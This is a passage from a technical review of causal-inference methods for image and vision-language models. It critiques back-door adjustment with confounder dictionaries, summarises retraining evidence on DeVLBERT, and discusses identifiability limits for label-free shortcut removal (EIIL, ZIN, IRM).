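LfF, JTT and DebiAN reduced reliance on the watermark but increased reliance on the background. On UrbanCars, they were hardly better than ERM, probably because a biased first network mainly reveals exceptions to the easiest cue. Sebra removes images from training as soon as the network has learned them, so it moves on from the background to the second object and then to the car. Sebra ranks the images in this order, then trains the network to produce similar features for images in the same class that have different ranks.

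Sebra's result shows that a method can handle two shortcuts without labels for either. Group DRO did slightly better, at 75.7%, but needed labels for both. The number of groups also doubles with every new two-valued cue. UrbanCars has eight groups, and ten cues would produce 2,048, most of them probably empty.

Li and colleagues' solution, Last Layer Ensemble, augments the images separately for each known type of shortcut. In Kappiyath and colleagues' comparison, it lost only 6.2 points with the watermark and 3.8 with random backgrounds. It doesn't need a label for each image, but it needs a list of the shortcuts, much as a confounder dictionary needs a list of contexts. Causal attention doesn't automatically avoid this problem. CaaM searches for splits in which its context features predict the label differently, and it could find splits based on the strongest cue and leave a weaker one in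 place. Chew and Wang's attention method, DAR, beat last-layer retraining on UrbanCars, but both methods used a balanced data set.

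## Whether the networks compute the adjustment they claim, and whether it produces the gains

Simpler remedies often perform as well as the causal methods, so it matters whether the causal part of these networks computes what its equations describe. For methods built on a confounder dictionary, much of this can be checked with a little algebra.

### A constant added to every score

Visual Commonsense R-CNN adds a context term to the score it computes from an object's features x. If it weighted the contexts only by their overall frequencies P(z), as back-door adjustment requires, that term would be the same for every image:

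$$\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(W_1x+W_2\sum_z P(z)\,z\Bigr)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_1x+b)$$

The vector b is equivalent to the bias, the constant that an ordinary classifier learns for each class. The dictionary therefore doesn't let the network make any new predictions, and W₁x can still contain any information in the features about the background.

Suppose a network classifies images as "cow" or "camel", and 60% of the images show grass while the rest show sand. If grass adds 2 to the "cow" score and sand adds 2 to the "camel" score, the average weighted by background frequency adds 1.2 to "cow" and 0.8 to "camel". This gives "cow" the same net advantage of 0.4 in every image, regardless of its background.

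Computing the average exactly, without the NWGM approximation, would make little difference. If the image's own features favor "cow" by an amount a, the exact average is 0.6σ(a + 2) + 0.4σ(a − 2), where σ is the sigmoid function. This rises with a, so the order of the images stays the same. The average changes the network's confidence and the point at which it switches from one class to the other, but it can't correct a network that ranks a camel on grass as more cow-like than a cow on sand.

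Training causes a further problem. Back-door adjustment estimates the label probability within each context, from images that have that context, and then averages the estimates. Visual Commonsense R-CNN and CONTA instead fit the averaged prediction directly to the labels. In the earlier example, 86% of the images with a cow-like shape show a cow, but the adjusted probability is 74%. A network given only the shape reaches its lowest training loss by predicting 0.86, and it can do so with or without a dictionary term in the score. To arrive at 0.74, it would have to learn the values 0.9 for grass and 0.5 for sand separately, and then average them without further fitting.

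*High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (2023) describes a method that trains its components separately before combining them and requires data on the confounder itself. According to the paper, if the confounder is a hidden variable that cannot be determined from the data, the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it may not approach the right answer even with unlimited data.

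### Weights that depend on the image

Visual Commonsense R-CNN and CONTA use attention to weight the contexts differently for each input, so the term they add is not a constant. But these weights differ from the P(z) in the adjustment formula, which is the same for every input.

Suppose attention gives grass a weight of 0.9 and sand 0.1 for a photograph of a pasture, and the reverse for a beach. Visual Commonsense R-CNN multiplies these weights by the frequencies. The table uses the same numbers as before to show what the context term then adds to each score.

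| Weighting | Image | Weight of grass | Weight of sand | Added to "cow" | Added to "camel" | Push toward "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies only | Pasture | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Frequencies only | Beach | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Attention times frequencies | Pasture | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 0.08 | +1.00 |
| Attention times frequencies | Beach | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.72 | −0.60 |

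If a cow's own features favor "cow" by 0.5, the network classifies it correctly in the pasture but as a camel on the beach. The context term has reproduced the error it was supposed to prevent. A network could well learn such weights, because they lower the training loss when most cows in the training images stand on grass.

The same problem appears in the probabilities. Among images with the cow-like shape, 90% had grass and 10% had sand. If attention learned these proportions, CONTA would give the ordinary observational answer, 0.86, because it treats all contexts as equally common. A rough version of Visual Commonsense R-CNN, which multiplies the proportions by the overall frequencies and rescales them to sum to one, would give weights of 0.93 and 0.07 and an answer of 0.87, even further from the adjusted value of 0.74. Attention need not learn these proportions, but nothing in the training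 loss pushes it toward the overall frequencies, 0.6 and 0.4.

In Visual Commonsense R-CNN, the attention weights also depend on the features of the neighboring object whose class the network has to predict, so they can carry information about that class as well as the context.

There is a defense of this design. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images*, use a dictionary to classify scans of tissue, and they place the attention inside the label probability:

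$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_i P\bigl(Y\mid X,\ \alpha_i(X)\,c_i\bigr)\,P(c_i)$$

Here cᵢ is a dictionary entry and αᵢ(X) is its attention weight. On this reading, P(cᵢ) stays fixed, and attention only describes how much context i would matter for this image. A label probability can depend on the image and context in any way, so the formula is valid.

But the defense doesn't solve the training problem, because the network never learns which context an image has, so the term for context i need not match the true label probability in that context. Lin and colleagues also set every P(cᵢ) to 1/K, where K is the number of entries, and call this a safe estimate. Dividing everything by K only rescales the context vector, which the next layer's weights can undo, so in practice the weighting comes entirely from attention.

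Zhang and colleagues' CONTA also uses equal frequencies, and a reviewer asked whether the objects' actual frequencies would be better. Zhang and colleagues explain in the paper that they wanted to go beyond the dataset's statistics. This is reasonable because equal weights describe an imaginary collection in which all contexts are equally common. But the weights would have to stay equal for every image, and attention changes them from one image to the next.

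Newer papers make the same substitution. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* uses learned prompts in place of the confounder's states and an attention-weighted sum in place of the sum over contexts.

### What it means to set an image

The formula also depends on the causal graph, in which the image X causes the label Y and the context influences both. But a photograph already contains its background, so setting X to a photograph of a cow on grass also sets the context to grass.

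Adjustment then requires the probability of "cow" for this exact photograph in a sand context, but the photograph cannot have a sand context because its pixels show grass. Positivity therefore fails for every image, not only for rare combinations such as cows in kitchens. The formula makes sense only if X means something narrower, such as the animal's shape, which can occur on both grass and sand. A network would first have to separate the shape from the background, which is the problem the adjustment was meant to solve.

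The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes how many methods work around the fact that the real causal features, the hidden factors that generated the image, are not observed. Methods based on adjustment implicitly replace these factors with information that a network decodes from the image. This makes the adjustment practical, but the decoded information may include the background.

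*Pearl Causal Hierarchy on Image Data* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal model in which the image is the effect. Concepts such as "there is a corgi" and "there is an apple" are the variables, and they generate the pixels together with unmodeled details. An intervention sets the apple variable to "present", which produces new pictures of some corgi with an apple. Adding an apple to one existing photograph and keeping everything else the same is a counterfactual, which requires more knowledge than an intervention. Even in this model, an instruction such as "spread the bird's wings" doesn't specify how far or at what angle. Zečević and colleagues suggest the term "intervention" may already be ill-posed for images.

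The direction of the arrow between image and label matters even more. If a cow's presence causes the picture to look as it does, changing the picture has no effect on whether a cow was there. In that graph,

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=P(Y)$$

for every image x. If half the animals are cows, the answer is 0.5 for a photograph of a cow and also for a photograph of a camel. A classifier that computed the causal effect correctly would be useless. What a user wants in this case is a prediction from the animal's features that still works when the background changes. That is a question about stable correlations, and not about the effect of the image on the animal.

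Zhang and colleagues reply to this objection in a footnote to the CONTA paper. They accept that labels cause images in some data, but believe this holds only for labels as simple as the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numbers. For complex scenes, they keep the arrow from image to label.

Whether the image causes the label Y depends on what Y is. If Y is the word an annotator writes down after looking at a photograph, the image does cause it, however simple or complex the scene, because a different photograph would change the word. If Y is a fact about the world, the causation usually runs the other way, even for complex labels. For example, a tumor changes the appearance of tissue in complicated ways, but changing the pixels of a scan does not give the patient a tumor. The complexity of the label therefore seems to be the wrong criterion for deciding the direction of causation.

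The graph assumes that context influences the recorded label, which is most plausible where context affects the annotators' judgment. In *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) study networks that label the emotions of people in photographs. They suggest that annotators tend to assign positive emotions to people surrounded by vegetation.

However, their data show how difficult adjustment would be. Among the most common scene types in EMOTIC, a set of photographs with emotion labels, about 40% for anger and 45% for happiness appeared either only with that emotion or only without it. Positivity fails for these scenes, and the data contain no examples from which to learn the missing probabilities.

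Other arrows in these graphs are uncertain too. In the graph for Zhang and colleagues' CONTA, the image X influences M, the description of its layout. A reviewer asked why the arrow did not run from M to X, since one could first choose the objects' shapes and positions and then fill in textures and lighting. Wang and colleagues argue that both directions are meaningful for pairs of objects, so the presence of a toilet can cause the presence of a person and vice versa. But a standard causal graph has no cycles, so it can contain at most one of these arrows. CONTA's meta-review, a summary of the reviewers' discussion, praised the experiments but suggested stating the causal assumptions and their implications more clearly.

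### Retraining DeVLBERT and ViLBERT on equal terms

A network can improve for reasons unrelated to its derivation, so the cause of its gains has to be tested separately. *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models* (Cornille, Laenen and Moens, 2022) reports the most thorough test. It examines Visual Commonsense R-CNN and a successor, DeVLBERT, which are both supposed to find confounders automatically and adjust for them.

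*DeVLBert* (2020) builds on ViLBERT, a transformer pretrained on captioned images to predict hidden words and image regions. It adds losses that predict words and objects using two confounder dictionaries, one for text and one for images. The model uses these losses and dictionaries only in pretraining, so when it is later trained on a task such as answering questions about images, it differs from ViLBERT only in its weights.

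Cornille and colleagues first compared the code with the back-door formula. Each variable in these models represents whether a type of object is present. Suppose rain clouds and sprinklers both lead to umbrellas and puddles. The formula then has four terms, for scenes with both, only clouds, only sprinklers, and neither. The networks use only two, one for "rain cloud present" and one for "sprinkler present".

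Cornille and colleagues proved that the two calculations can agree, apart from scaling factors, but only under two assumptions that neither original paper had specified:

- The confounders must be independent of each other. This would fail if people turned off their sprinklers when it rained.
- The network represents a scene by averaging the vectors of the confounders that are present, with zeros for those that are absent. This average must be different for every possible combination.

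They found two more mismatches in DeVLBERT. First, its added losses are computed on predictions made from the pooled confounder vector alone, so the supposed cause X drops out of the formula. Second, the network predicts the class of the same object it uses to select the confounders. With only one object instead of a pair, the network searches for causes of that object, not for confounders.

The experimental setup in the DeVLBERT paper also favored the new model over ViLBERT. DeVLBERT trained for 24 passes through the data, compared with 10 for ViLBERT. DeVLBERT hid a larger share of image regions in the second half of training. On the final tasks, DeVLBERT's results came from the version with the best validation score, while ViLBERT's came from the last version saved.

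Cornille and colleagues retrained both models five times each, with the same schedule, masking and rule for choosing the final version. They also trained two variants of DeVLBERT once each. The first removed the frequencies P(z), and the second replaced them with the frequency of each dictionary class among the examples that contained the class to be predicted. The second variant restores the dependence that adjustment is supposed to remove, so it should do worse if adjustment produces the gains.

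The table shows three results in percent, with standard deviations for the repeated runs. In image retrieval, the model searches for the photograph that matches a caption, and the score is how often it ranks that photograph first. In zero-shot retrieval, the model does the same task without being trained for it.

| Model | Image retrieval | Zero-shot retrieval | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
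| ViLBERT, as originally reported | 58.20 | 31.90 | 70.90 |
| DeVLBERT, as originally reported | 61.60 | 36.00 | 71.50 |
| ViLBERT, retrained | 62.13 ± 0.61 | 34.20 ± 1.17 | 70.45 ± 0.42 |
| DeVLBERT, retrained | 61.06 ± 1.04 | 35.19 ± 0.97 | 71.05 ± 0.06 |
| DeVLBERT without frequencies | 61.12 | 34.08 | 70.76 |
| DeVLBERT with dependent frequencies | 63.70 | 32.40 | 70.29 |

For image retrieval, DeVLBERT's reported advantage of 3.4 points over ViLBERT became a disadvantage of 1.1, mostly because ViLBERT improved by almost four points with the new training schedule. For zero-shot retrieval, DeVLBERT's advantage fell from 4.1 points to 1.0, which is within the variation between runs.

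In question answering, by contrast, DeVLBERT's advantage was 0.60 points, exactly as in the original report. Judging from the standard deviations, this is about three times the standard error of the difference. Cornille and colleagues conclude that there was no noticeable improvement across the tasks, which is fair for retrieval but a little too strong for question answering, where there may be a small benefit. Even so, it is much smaller than the retrieval gains that had made DeVLBERT look impressive.

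The two variants test whether such a benefit comes from adjustment. Removing the frequencies hardly changed the image retrieval score and lowered the other scores by 1.1 and 0.3 points. The variant with dependent frequencies had the best image retrieval score, but scored 2.8 points lower than DeVLBERT in zero-shot retrieval and 0.8 points lower in question answering. Cornille and colleagues see no consistent loss in these results and conclude that the frequencies are not a key component. Each variant was run only once, so the evidence is only suggestive, and the second variant's losses may mean that adjustment does contribute to the benefit.

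They propose that any benefit may instead come from regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data. The dictionary contains an average vector for each class, so training with it may keep the network's representation of an object close to its class average. This effect would need neither a causal graph nor the right frequencies.

### Whether better detection of causes improved the scores

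The causal explanation also implies that attention should select real causes. To check this, Cornille and colleagues needed to know which objects cause others to be present. DeVLBERT distinguishes 1,600 types of object, which form 2.56 million ordered pairs. The researchers chose 1,000 pairs whose members appeared together unusually often and asked five paid workers about each pair.

The workers decided whether the first object in each pair caused the second, the second caused the first, or something else caused both. "Cause" meant that adding or removing one object would change the chance of seeing the other. For example, they judged that a skater causes a trick, and that an office causes laptops. At least four of the five workers agreed on 595 pairs, which became the test set.

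The test measured how well attention ranked an object's true causes above its effects and things that merely co-occur with it. A perfect ranking would score 1.

| Model | Ranking score | Difference from random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DeVLBERT, retrained | 0.81 ± 0.03 | +0.10 |
| DeVLBERT without frequencies | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| DeVLBERT, published weights | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| DeVLBERT with dependent frequencies | 0.65 | −0.05 |

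The retrained models ranked causes better than chance, but better ranking did not go with better task results. The developers' published weights, which Cornille and colleagues trained further for each task, ranked causes worse than chance but had the highest zero-shot retrieval score, 37.42%. The model with dependent frequencies was worst at ranking causes and best at image retrieval. Four versions of one model are too few to rule out a relationship, but they provide no evidence for the causal explanation.

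The attention weights looked even less causal. For the ten most common objects, the published model gave "butter knife" between 91% and 97% of its attention on average, whether the object was a man, a tree or the sky. Its context vector was therefore almost the same for each of these objects, which makes it close to the constant in the algebra above. The retrained model spread its attention more widely, but often favored the same few entries, such as "key" and "brick", for unrelated objects. In a few examples from question answering, the DeVLBERT models attended no more than ViLBERT did to objects that were causes of a word in the question.

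Cornille and colleagues suggest that the entries' own vectors influenced the attention weights more than the match between an entry and an object did. Training rewards only correct predictions, so there is little reason to interpret a high weight as a sign of causation.

These results cover one family of models on vision-language tasks, but not Visual Commonsense R-CNN, CONTA or any image classifier. Some links had stopped working, so the training set had 2.9 million captioned images instead of the original 3.1 million, which may explain why the retrained DeVLBERT fell short of its reported scores. The tests involved only a loosely defined distribution shift, from captions collected automatically on the web to captions written by people for the task. Cornille and colleagues recommend tests in which certain correlations are known to change.

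The researchers who built the two models do not seem to have published a reply. Other experiments do, however, bear on the same question.

### Other tests of the causal term

Yang and colleagues' study of emotions has one of the most informative comparisons, because it removes the two kinds of weight separately. Their module uses the same additive score as Visual Commonsense R-CNN. To build the dictionary, they hide the person in each training photograph, compute features of the remaining scene and group them into 256 typical contexts. They add the module to several networks, including EMOT-Net and the stronger EmotiCon. The table shows mean average precision on EMOTIC, in percent.

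| Version | EMOT-Net | EmotiCon |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 27.93 | 35.28 |
| Full module | 30.88 | 39.13 |
| Module without frequencies P(z) | 30.63 | 39.05 |
| Module without attention | 30.05 | 38.53 |
| Module with a random dictionary | 26.56 | 35.12 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that both the frequencies and the attention weights are indispensable. But removing the frequencies, which the formula requires, lowered scores by only 0.25 and 0.08 points, less than removing attention, which the formula does not contain. Removing attention also lowered scores more for both networks on their other two datasets.

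The version without attention is the most puzzling, because its context vector is the same for every image, yet it kept 2.12 of the 2.95 points gained with EMOT-Net and 3.25 of the 3.85 gained with EmotiCon. Average precision depends only on how a model ranks the images for each emotion. If the final classifier is linear, the constant vector adds the same amount to every image's score for an emotion and leaves the ranking unchanged. If it isn't linear, an ordinary bias term could supply the same shift.

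Most of the gain must therefore have another source, such as the module's extra trainable layer or the module's effect on training. The version with the random dictionary complicates this explanation, since it had the same extra layer but showed no gain. Random vectors may have disrupted training, or the results may vary a lot from run to run. Yang and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. Testing the extra layer without a dictionary would be a useful control.

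In Visual Commonsense R-CNN, by contrast, removing attention eliminated nearly all of the advantage over features trained without adjustment. Attention's contribution differed between the two experiments, but the frequency-weighted average, the part that comes from the back-door formula, does not convincingly explain the gains in either.

CONTA has better evidence that its context map is useful. The *Appendix for “Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation”* (2020) repeats a control in which the classifier receives the image's own predicted mask instead of the context map. For all four base methods on both datasets, the control scored 0.1 to 1.2 points below the base method, while CONTA scored above it. Feeding a mask back into the classifier is therefore not enough to produce the gain.

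But this check does not isolate the effect of the adjustment. One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked for a version that builds the context map from the class averages alone, with weights that do not depend on the image, as in the formula. Another asked for a comparison with repeated self-training, in which a segmentation network learns from its own predicted masks without a context map. Neither experiment appears in the paper's ablations or appendix. The first would be especially informative because the appendix assumes a linear score to justify moving the average inside the softmax, and with a linear score, a context map that ignored the image would again add only a constant.

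*Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference* (2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion than Cornille and colleagues. It uses Flickr30K, the same collection of captioned photographs they used for retrieval. Its model has one confounder dictionary for images and another for language. Performance fell when either was missing, and the paper credits back-door adjustment with a substantial improvement. This is evidence that the dictionaries help, but removing one also removes the features it supplies, so the comparison can't show whether the gain comes from adjustment, regularization or useful extra information.

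Lin and colleagues, who did not develop the original method, tested it in pathology. Their network divides a large scan of tissue into thousands of patches and combines their features to predict whether the scan shows cancer. They were concerned that the network might rely on the color of the stain, which varies between laboratories. They trained the network in the usual way, clustered the features of whole scans to form a dictionary, and then added another stage of training with the adjustment.

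With one standard network, this raised accuracy on Camelyon16, a set of lymph node scans, from 84.50% to 88.37%, a difference of only five scans in a test set of 129. Because the method adds a training stage, the baseline also needs the same amount of extra training for a fair comparison, as the ViLBERT results show.

Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training*, tested the same kind of adjustment under a real distribution shift. They used scans from five Dutch medical centers and always tested on a center absent from training. They also built networks that connect neighboring patches in a graph, so the networks can use the arrangement of the tissue. They had proposed combining the two approaches, but found that the graph networks alone did better than networks with the added causal stage. In their view, the graphs alone achieved the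 generalization they had expected from the adjustment.

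## Whether confounders can be found without labels

CaaM and several other methods try to separate an object from its context without context labels, using only the photographs and class labels that mislead an ordinary network. In general, these are not enough, because two causal processes can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which features the network should rely on and which it should ignore. A method that succeeds therefore relies on some further assumption or information about which features count as context, and it will fail where that assumption is wrong.

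### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose each image shows a colored shape and has one of two labels. The shape matches the label in 80% of the images and the color matches it in 90%. Mismatches in shape and color are independent, so both features match in 72% of the images, only the color in 18%, only the shape in 8%, and neither in 2%. Two sources each supplied half of the images, but nobody recorded which images came from which.

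At least two worlds fit this description. In World A, the shape causes the label, and the label influences the color. In World B, the color causes the label, and the label influences the shape. The table shows the percentage of the time each feature matches the label.

| World and feature | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources pooled | A new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, shape | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
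| World A, color | 85 | 95 | 90 | 10 |
| World B, shape | 75 | 85 | 80 | 10 |
| World B, color | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

On the new source, a classifier that uses only shape is right 80% of the time in World A and 10% of the time in World B. One that uses only color is right 10% of the time in World A and 90% in World B. The pooled images and labels are the same in both worlds, so a procedure that receives nothing else can't pick the better classifier in both. More images from the same sources wouldn't help, because the pooled proportions are identical, but a record of which source each image came from would. It would show that the accuracy of color varies between sources in World A and the accuracy of shape varies in World B.

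Color is a better guide than shape to whether a tomato is ripe, so we can't assume that we live in World A just because shape seems more essential to an object than color.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly the same example, with shape matching the label in 75% of images and color in 85%, and tests it on colored handwritten digits. The stable feature was shape in one data set and color in the other. The unstable feature matched the label in only 10% of the test images. LfF and EIIL both use a biased network's behavior to guess which images are exceptions.

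| Method | Knows the sources | Accuracy when shape is stable (%) | Accuracy when color is stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Only IRM, which was given the sources, did well on both data sets. EIIL appears to solve the problem only in the first column of results.

### The general results

Lin and colleagues also prove that such pairs of worlds always exist. They assume an acyclic structural causal model in which the stable features are the direct causes of the label. They also assume that the image is a function of the stable and spurious features, that both could in principle be recovered from the image, and that the data pool several environments without recording them. The theorem's only other condition is that the joint distribution of the spurious features and the label is not zero.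 For any such data, there is another causal process that produces the same images and labels but in which at least one of the spurious features is stable.

When there is one stable feature, the proof swaps its role with that of the spurious features. It draws the spurious features first, generates the label from them with the probabilities found in the data, and then generates the originally stable feature from the spurious features and the label.

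The causal hierarchy theorem is a broader result that covers causal questions of every kind. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* distinguishes three levels of question: what we would observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. The theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. It assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and a graph without cycles, but it allows hidden causes that influence several variables at once. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

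Every model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. In one model from the paper's medical example, a treatment has no effect and half of all patients recover. In the other, a quarter of patients would recover only with the treatment but never receive it. Both models produce the same records, in which treatment and recovery are unrelated. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first model and raise it to 75% in the second.

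The two worlds of shapes and colors differ in the same way. If somebody repainted the objects at random, the color would match the label 50% of the time in World A but 90% in World B.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the argument to neural networks, since many networks can fit the same observations equally well but predict different effects of interventions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) applies the same point to learned representations and concludes that even an arbitrarily expressive network can't generally recover the effects of interventions from observations alone.

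These theorems don't rule out causal inference from photographs. Back-door adjustment works out the effect of an intervention from observations, given a causal graph and a measured confounder. The theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy* is explicitly about data without such assumptions. But a confounder dictionary does not count as a measurement of the confounder, because the network learns the dictionary from the same images.

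### Building splits from a biased network

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover the missing environments from the mistakes of an ordinary network. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference network Φ̃, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training images into two environments in which the reference network's predictions are as unstable as possible.
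3. Train a new network on these environments with IRM or Group DRO.

The second step uses the gradient penalty from IRM, but maximizes it instead of minimizing it:

$$\max_{q}\ \Bigl\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\bigl(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)\Bigr\rVert$$

Here qᵢ(e) is the probability that image i belongs to environment e, and w is the same dummy multiplier as in IRM.

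Suppose there are 10,000 images from World A, and the reference network relies only on color. EIIL would put the 9,000 images whose color matches the label in one environment and the other 1,000 in a second. Red then always goes with one label in the first environment and with the other label in the second, so IRM has to reject color. Shape matches the label in 80% of the images in both environments (7,200 of 9,000 and 800 of 1,000), so IRM keeps it. Creager and colleagues prove that, for binary features and two environments, no other split makes a color-only network look less stable.

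In World B, EIIL would produce the same split and again keep shape, which is now the wrong feature. This explains its 17.8% accuracy when color was stable.

EIIL works well on benchmarks where the assumption holds. In Creager and colleagues' own test on digits with a misleading color, it reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for ERM and 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. The highest possible accuracy was 75%, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. On Waterbirds, EIIL with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while Group DRO with context labels reached 84.6%. EIIL put most of the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, in the same inferred environment. The researchers call their results optimistic because they reused settings that others had tuned on validation samples.

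They also tested when the method fails by changing the share of wrong labels in the digit data. With more than 20% wrong, color predicted the label better than shape, ERM relied on color, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% wrong, shape was the better predictor. ERM then did well, but EIIL failed because it built its splits around shape and trained the new network to ignore it. When they used a reference network programmed to use only color, EIIL did well at every noise level. The splitting step therefore works as intended if the reference network relies on the spurious feature.

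EIIL can repair a network that has learned a shortcut, but it can also ruin one that ordinary training got right. Telling which case applies requires evidence from outside the training set. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of shift expected later, but that data would itself be information about environments.

### What extra information has to provide

Lin and colleagues propose using information that often comes with a photograph, such as its time and place. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns each image to an environment on the basis of this information, Z. Two conditions decide whether it can find the stable features X_v:

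$$H\bigl(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z)\bigr)=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H\bigl(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z)\bigr)\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the label. Under the first condition, the environment never adds information about the label once the stable features are known. Under the second, for each spurious feature X_s^k, at least one split exposes that feature as unstable.

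Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient if the classifier is flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and combining a spurious feature with others doesn't hide its instability. Under similar assumptions, they also prove that ZIN fails if either condition is missing. The proofs cover features that are available separately or mixed linearly, but not features that a deep network extracts from pixels.

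Letting an algorithm sort images freely is risky because it may violate the first condition. If the split can depend on the label, the algorithm can put all the cows in one environment and all the other animals in another. The environment then reveals the label, and even the shape of a cow looks unstable. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL violates this condition because it gives every image its own adjustable assignment.

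In a simulation, the stable feature matched the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the south of a map and 80% in the north. The table shows accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Information used to form the environments | Worst accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 16.6 |
| East–west position | 16.8 |
| North–south position | 77.2 |
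| The features themselves | 26.0 |
| The features and the label | 58.9 |

Sorting by features and label did much worse than sorting by the one piece of information that separated the environments. It still did far better than ERM, so a method can help even when a condition is violated. East–west position had almost no effect because the spurious correlation doesn't vary in that direction.

Results were more gradual on real photographs, where the task was to recognize smiling in CelebA portraits. Smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN had no gender labels but could use annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for ERM, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Related information can therefore replace much of what a context label provides, though it also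 takes effort to collect.

The extra information must not be a direct cause or effect of the label. This could rule out camera location for wildlife photographs, because location affects which species appear. Climate measurements violated the condition in the same way when Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data. Accuracy in a new region was 62.5% with climate measurements and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. EIIL reached 64.8% without either, so its assumption seems to have suited that task.

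### When IRM fails with known environments

Even a complete record of the environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze IRM in a simple model with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. Each image depends on stable features z_c and environmental features z_e, which follow normal distributions:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

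The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. When the image and the representation that IRM learns are both linear functions of these features, IRM finds the best stable classifier if the number of environments E is greater than the number of environmental dimensions d_e. If E ≤ d_e, its solution relies on environmental features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best stable one.

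A small example shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose the background has two measurements, greenness and brightness. Both are positive on average for cows and equally negative for camels, and their noise is the same everywhere. Cows average 1 for greenness and 2 for brightness in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. Each measurement is unstable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so it looks as reliable as the animal's shape. In a third environment where both measurements average 1, the sum would average only 2, which would show that it is unstable too. With more background measurements, there are more such combinations to rule out.

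Real backgrounds vary in far more than two ways, while the experiments in this section used two to four training environments. The threshold holds only for linear models, but the nonlinear result is not much more encouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some classifiers come very close to minimizing IRM's objective and behave like the best stable classifier on the training environments, but like ERM in sufficiently different environments. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, accuracy is almost zero. The theorem does not show that training would find such classifiers. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) adds that the proof relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a network can memorize them.

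Their own paper describes a different problem, which arises with only two binary features. In their example, the shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The color disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in a new environment. They compare ERM with two versions of IRM. The ideal version requires the classifier to be optimal in every environment, while the practical version uses the gradient penalty. The table gives the loss, which is half the squared error.

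| Training | First environment | Second environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM did worse in the new environment than ERM, the method it was supposed to improve on. The penalty in practical IRM only measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the loss. The learned classifier is too confident when shape and color agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these errors cancel out in the training environments. Kamath and colleagues show that practical IRM can fail this way even with infinitely many training environments. In this example, all three classifiers still choose the label that matches the shape, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy. On the original colored digits, where color is the stronger cue, practical IRM does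 find the stable classifier.

### Assumptions that supply the missing information

Defenders of label-free methods can reply that no method relies on images and labels alone. Each also has an architecture and a training procedure, and may use object masks or text descriptions. Lin and colleagues believe that implicit assumptions of this kind explain why existing methods succeed on their benchmarks. This is a good reply, but each source of information helps identify confounders only in some cases.

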